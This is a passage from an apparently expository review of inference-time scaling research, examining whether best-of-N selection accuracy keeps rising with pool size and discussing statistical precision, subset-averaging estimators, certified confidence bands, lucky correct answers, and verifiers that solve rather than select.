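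The experiments show that comparing candidates often improves accuracy at a given pool size, but they give much weaker evidence that it keeps accuracy rising as the pool grows. The only clear reversal of a decline was on OlympiadBench, with at most 64 answers, and a weighted vote had the same effect. None of these experiments tracked a tournament's accuracy as the pool grew past 400 samples, the point at which accuracy with the 2021 verifier began to fall. A knockout among 1,000 answers with ten comparisons per match would take 9,990 comparisons per problem, about as many as the checks that Zhao and colleagues ran on 200 answers.

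## How much does a rising curve prove?

Selection accuracy can rise with N even as the verifier picks persuasive wrong answers more often. Growing coverage is one reason. The rise can also come from averaging over dissimilar problems, from chance, from lucky answers that count as correct, or from a verifier that solves the problems itself.

### Gains on hard problems can hide losses on easy ones

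Suppose that 80% of the problems in a test set are easy and 20% are hard. As the pool of sampled answers grows, accuracy falls from 98% to 96% on the easy problems and rises from 10% to 40% on the hard ones, so overall accuracy rises from 80.4% to 84.8%. In a set of 500 problems, the system solves 30 more hard problems and 8 fewer easy ones, which doubles its failures on easy problems from 8 to 16. If a still larger pool lowers accuracy on the easy problems to 92% and raises it on the hard ones only to 45%, overall accuracy drops to 82.6%. A study that stopped sampling at 84.8% would miss this drop and report a steady rise.

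Plotting separate curves for easy and hard problems shows this, as Lightman and colleagues' breakdown did for their outcome verifier. Plotting a curve for each problem shows more. In *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) plotted 60 MATH-500 problems, using a reward model to rank answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Average accuracy rose smoothly, while accuracies on single problems were spread from 0% to 100%.

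Accuracy curves for individual problems need several pools of samples per problem. With only one pool, the result at full pool size is a single right or wrong answer, so every curve ends at 0% or 100%. Some curves will also fall by chance. To test whether accuracy really declines on a group of problems, researchers should choose the group using one set of samples and measure it on another.

### How precise are the leading results?

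The formula for the standard error of repeated verdicts, √(p(1 − p)/n), also gives the standard error when a share p of n problems is solved. The table lists standard errors for the main results of the two studies that found a rise.

| Study | Test | Solved | Accuracy | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightman and colleagues | MATH | 391 of 500 | 78.2% | 1.8 |
| Zhao and colleagues | MATH | 467 of 500 | 93.4% | 1.1 |
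| Zhao and colleagues | LiveBench Math | 135 of 200 | 67.5% | 3.3 |
| Zhao and colleagues | LiveBench Reasoning | 97 of 140 | 69.3% | 3.9 |
| Zhao and colleagues | AIME | 8 of 15 | 53.3% | 13 |

Zhao and colleagues report that their method beat OpenAI's o1-preview on the AIME by 8 questions to 7. A 95% confidence interval for their method's score runs from about 27% to 79%.

Comparing two methods on the same problems is more precise, because only the problems where their results differ affect the comparison. The step-level verifier of Lightman and colleagues solved 29 more problems than the outcome verifier. If it alone solved 45 problems and the outcome verifier alone solved 16, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.5 points, well below the gap of 5.8 points. The AIME comparison with majority voting is much weaker evidence. Even if self-verification solved the same four questions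 as the vote plus four more, there is a one in eight chance that either method would win all four questions on which they differed if the two were equally good.

The same reasoning applies to the end of a curve. Suppose that 15 of 500 problems turn from wrong to right between 1,000 and 1,860 samples and 10 turn from right to wrong. Accuracy rises by one point, with a standard error of one point. Chance could easily produce that rise even if the true curve were flat.

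Chance also affects which answers the generator writes. Lightman and colleagues showed this variation by drawing many random subsets from the 1,860 solutions to each problem, but only for N up to 1,000. Two subsets of 1,000 share about 538 solutions on average, so they agree more closely than two newly generated sets of 1,000 would. At N = 1,860 the only subset is the full pool, so this method can't show any variation, although a new pool could still give a different result.

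### Averaging over every subset of a pool

Instead of drawing random subsets, one can calculate the average over all of them. Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *V-STaR*, give a formula for this. Sort the M answers in a pool by score, and let α₀ be 1 if the top answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, α₁ the same for the second answer, and so on. The answer in position i wins in a subset of size N if the subset contains it and draws its other N − 1 answers from the M − i − 1 below it. Estimated accuracy is therefore

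Σ C(M − i − 1, N − 1) αᵢ / C(M, N), with i running from 0 to M − N,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

In one example, ten answers ranked from highest score to lowest are right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong. There are 210 subsets of four. The verifier picks the top answer in 84 of them and the other right answers in 35, 20, 4 and 0. The estimated accuracy for N = 4 is therefore 143/210, or 68%.

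The formula assumes that no two answers have the same score. In the example, the fifth and sixth answers are tied, and swapping them changes the estimate to 71%. Ties matter for scores like those of Zhao and colleagues, which can take only 51 values. Sarkar and Baichoo's version of the formula averages over tied answers, which makes the estimate in the example 70%.

Hosseini and colleagues describe their estimate as "without variance". Choosing the subsets adds no variance, but sampling the pool does. In the example, estimated accuracy is 50% for N = 1, 90% for N = 9 and 100% for N = 10. The last two figures depend almost entirely on one answer. If the wrong answer in second place had scored slightly higher than the right one in first place, those two figures would be 10% and 0%.

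A pool therefore needs to be much larger than the largest N on the plot. For a single problem, Sarkar and Baichoo prove that the variance of the estimate is at most

N/(2eM) + (N/M)² + 1/M, where e is about 2.718.

With a pool of 1,860 samples, this limits the standard deviation to 0.12 at N = 100. At N = 1,000 the bound is too loose to be useful. Averaging over 500 problems reduces this noise, but no calculation on the pool can reveal a wrong answer that isn't in it. If the generator writes a particular persuasive wrong answer once in 1,860 samples on average, a pool of that size has a 37% chance of not containing it.

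Neighboring points on the curve also rely on mostly the same answers, so a smooth rise through 20 points is not 20 independent confirmations. The method does make it easy to check large N. With 1,000 GSM8K solutions per problem, Hosseini and colleagues found that their verifier's lead over majority voting started to shrink slightly beyond 64 samples.

### Certifying the whole curve

People usually look at a curve before choosing how many samples to draw. An ordinary 95% confidence interval at each N is not enough for that choice, because with 64 values of N, at least one interval is likely to miss the true accuracy, and the best-looking point may be best by luck. Sarkar and Baichoo construct a band that, with at least 95% probability, contains the true accuracy at every N up to a chosen maximum. This guarantee holds for any distribution of scores.

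Their method uses every question in each round. This removes the variation between questions, which made up about three quarters of the variance at N = 64 in their stored data. In each pair of rounds, it draws two fresh sequences of answers to every question and checks whether the answer selected from each is right. If a selected answer is right with probability p, the two results differ with probability 2p(1 − p), twice the variance of one result, so disagreements measure the remaining noise directly. Once the band is narrow enough at the largest values of N, later sequences can be shorter.

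Few answers need a label, because only an answer that outscores all earlier ones in its sequence can be selected. Without ties, the kth answer has a 1/k probability of outscoring all earlier ones, so a sequence of 64 needs about 4.7 labels on average. For 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, the method certified the curve up to N = 64 to within 1/32, or 3.1 percentage points. It used 79,133 answers and 6,160 labels. Many answers were identical, so the labels required 256 calls to the grader. A standard design with a fixed sample size would have needed 192,000 answers.

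The result shows why certification alone is not enough. The verifier scored each answer by the average log-probability that the generator gave to its own text. On a separate reference set of 409,448 answers, selection accuracy rose from 73.6% with one sample to 76.7% with 64, while coverage rose to 96.0%. Conditional selection accuracy, which is always 100% with one sample, therefore fell to 80%. Majority voting did better than this verifier, reaching 78.7%. The 3.1-point rise in selection accuracy is also no larger than the band's half-width, so a band this wide could not have ruled out a flat curve.

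A narrower band or a larger N requires more samples. A rare high-scoring answer can change accuracy at N even if its frequency is only a small multiple of 1/N, so any valid method must sample enough to rule out such answers. The method also starts with two full sequences of answers per problem, each as long as the largest N. For 500 problems and N up to 1,860, it starts with 1.86 million answers, twice as many as Lightman and colleagues generated.

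The guarantee covers only the questions tested. Sarkar and Baichoo show how to extend it to unseen questions from the same source by widening the band. With 100 questions, their formula adds about 20 points on each side and lowers the confidence to 90%.

### Right answers with faulty reasoning

Most of the experiments on mathematics check only the final answer, so they can label a solution correct even when its reasoning is faulty. Suppose that accuracy rises from 70% to 74% as more answers are sampled, but the share of these correct answers with faulty reasoning rises from 5% to 12%. The share of problems where the selected solution has both a correct answer and sound reasoning then falls from 66.5% to 65.1%.

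Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people regrade solutions selected from pools of up to 256. On AIME problems, accuracy generally rose with pool size under both the original and the human grading. The original grading gave higher accuracy at every pool size, so its curves were too high but their direction was right. One solution by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct described seven steps, such as deriving a formula and simplifying it, without carrying out any of them, and then gave the right answer, 245.

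Faulty solutions were more common on harder problems, and they inflated coverage more than selection accuracy. Conditional selection accuracy can therefore understate a verifier's accuracy, as with the lucky guesses on LiveBench Reasoning.

Estimates of how often right answers rest on bad reasoning vary widely with how bad reasoning is defined. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) counts solutions that guess or search where the problem calls for a derivation. The share of right answers reached this way was 2.2% on common problems and 28.3% on olympiad problems. But in one of its examples, a model had to factor a 32-digit number into six consecutive primes and found them by searching near the number's sixth root. Multiplying the primes confirms the answer, so a user would have little reason to object to the search.

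Fewer right answers count as having flawed reasoning when the definition of a flaw is stricter. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 solutions that contained an error but reached the right answer. Only two lacked a valid argument for the answer. In the others, the model had repaired the error or the answer did not depend on it. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) used a panel of models to look for defects in solutions to 2026 AIME problems. It found an average of 0.17 fatal defects in solutions with right answers and 2.31 in those with wrong ones, so at most 17% of the right answers had a fatal defect.

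How often a right final answer comes with a valid proof also depends on the generator. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had people check the full proofs behind right final answers. When a valid proof was required, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. A separate experiment found that selection still helped under this stricter standard. Best-of-N raised the share of valid proofs from 26% to 36%, and ranking proofs against one another raised it to 47%.

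Verifiers differ in how well they catch lucky solutions, which reach the right answer despite fatal errors. The benchmark that Zhao and colleagues built includes such solutions, of which o1-preview rejected 80% and GPT-4o rejected 22%. Grading by final answer doesn't count these rejections in o1-preview's favor, and can lower its score if it rejects a lucky solution and selects one with a wrong answer instead. The comparison by Lightman and colleagues may therefore understate the step-level verifier's advantage, since that verifier was trained to reject lucky solutions and the outcome verifier was trained to accept them. For any particular curve, having people regrade a random sample of the selected solutions, at a small N and at the largest, would show how much of the rise comes from sound solutions.

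### Selecting or solving?

A strong verifier might ignore the candidates' reasoning, solve the problem itself and pick a candidate that agrees with its own answer. Suppose it solves 90% of problems alone, whether or not the generator can solve them. If coverage rises from 60% to 88% as the pool grows, selection accuracy rises from 54% to 79%. That is a large improvement, but asking the verifier directly would give 90% with less computation.

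*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) separates selecting from solving on questions about long videos. The generator, Qwen3.5-27B, answers each multiple-choice question eight times. A second model, the verifier, receives these candidate answers and frames from the video, then chooses an answer. Unlike a verifier that only assigns scores, it can name an option outside the candidates if it ignores them, so the first control gives credit only if the chosen answer is among them. In the second control, the verifier answers the same questions without seeing the candidates. The *selection increment* is its accuracy with the candidates minus its accuracy without them.

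The table gives results for two verifiers on Video-Holmes, a set of 1,837 questions with six options each. Coverage was 78.8%.

| Verifier | Without candidates | With candidates | Selection increment | Compared with majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision (weak) | 32.5% | 51.8% | +19.3 | −7.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (strong) | 59.4% | 61.9% | +2.5 | +2.8 |

The weak verifier gained far more from the candidates but still did worse than the vote. The strong one beat the vote mainly because it could answer the questions itself. On TempCompass, another benchmark, Muse beat the vote by 7.9 points with the candidates but was 1.1 points more accurate without them than with them, so its whole advantage came from answering the questions itself. The scoring policy also mattered. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest lead over the vote on Video-Holmes, 3.1 points, but under the stricter scoring this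 lead was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

A large increment does not prove good judgment either, because a verifier could produce one by picking the most common candidate. When Qwen3.5-27B checked its own answers on TempCompass, it chose the most common one 95% of the time. The selected answers therefore need to be compared with both the verifier's own answers and the vote.

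In self-verification, the same model generates and checks answers, so a majority vote shows how well it does by solving a problem repeatedly without seeing candidates. On AIME, Zhao and colleagues report that a vote over 10,000 answers was no more accurate than one over 50. Their procedure made 10,000 checks per question, so the larger vote used about as many model calls, and repeated solving alone doesn't explain the eight questions that self-verification got right. The step-level verifier of Lightman and colleagues had less opportunity to solve problems because it scored each solution in one pass without writing anything. But they did not test how many problems its underlying model could solve alone after the same training.

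### What a convincing study would report

A convincing study would plot accuracy for single problems, or at least for groups with similar solve rates, using several independent pools for each. It would report conditional selection accuracy both for all problems with a right answer in the current pool and for a fixed set of problems that already had one in a small pool. Using a fixed set would prevent newly covered problems from changing the average.

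It would also publish the score distributions for right and wrong answers on each problem, with enough detail at the top to show whether the share of right answers keeps rising with the score. Even with 10,000 samples per problem, the top 0.1% is only ten answers, so researchers would have to combine problems of similar difficulty to estimate that share.

Finally, N should go well past the last observed gain, until coverage has almost stopped growing and can no longer offset the verifier's mistakes. Testing small pools is not enough, because accuracy in them does not determine accuracy in large ones. Sarkar and Baichoo examined 217 combinations of answers and scores, and by N = 64 none had fallen more than 3.1 points below its peak. Accuracy could still decline even after 1,860 samples. If none of those samples is a wrong answer that outscores the right ones, such answers could still make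 up as much as one sample in 620 on that problem, at 95% confidence.

Generating enough answers is now affordable for some tasks. Sarkar and Baichoo paid $17.24 for 716,384 answers to their multiple-choice questions. At that price, five million answers, or 10,000 for each of 500 problems, would cost about $120. Longer solutions would cost more, and a learned verifier would still have to score them all.
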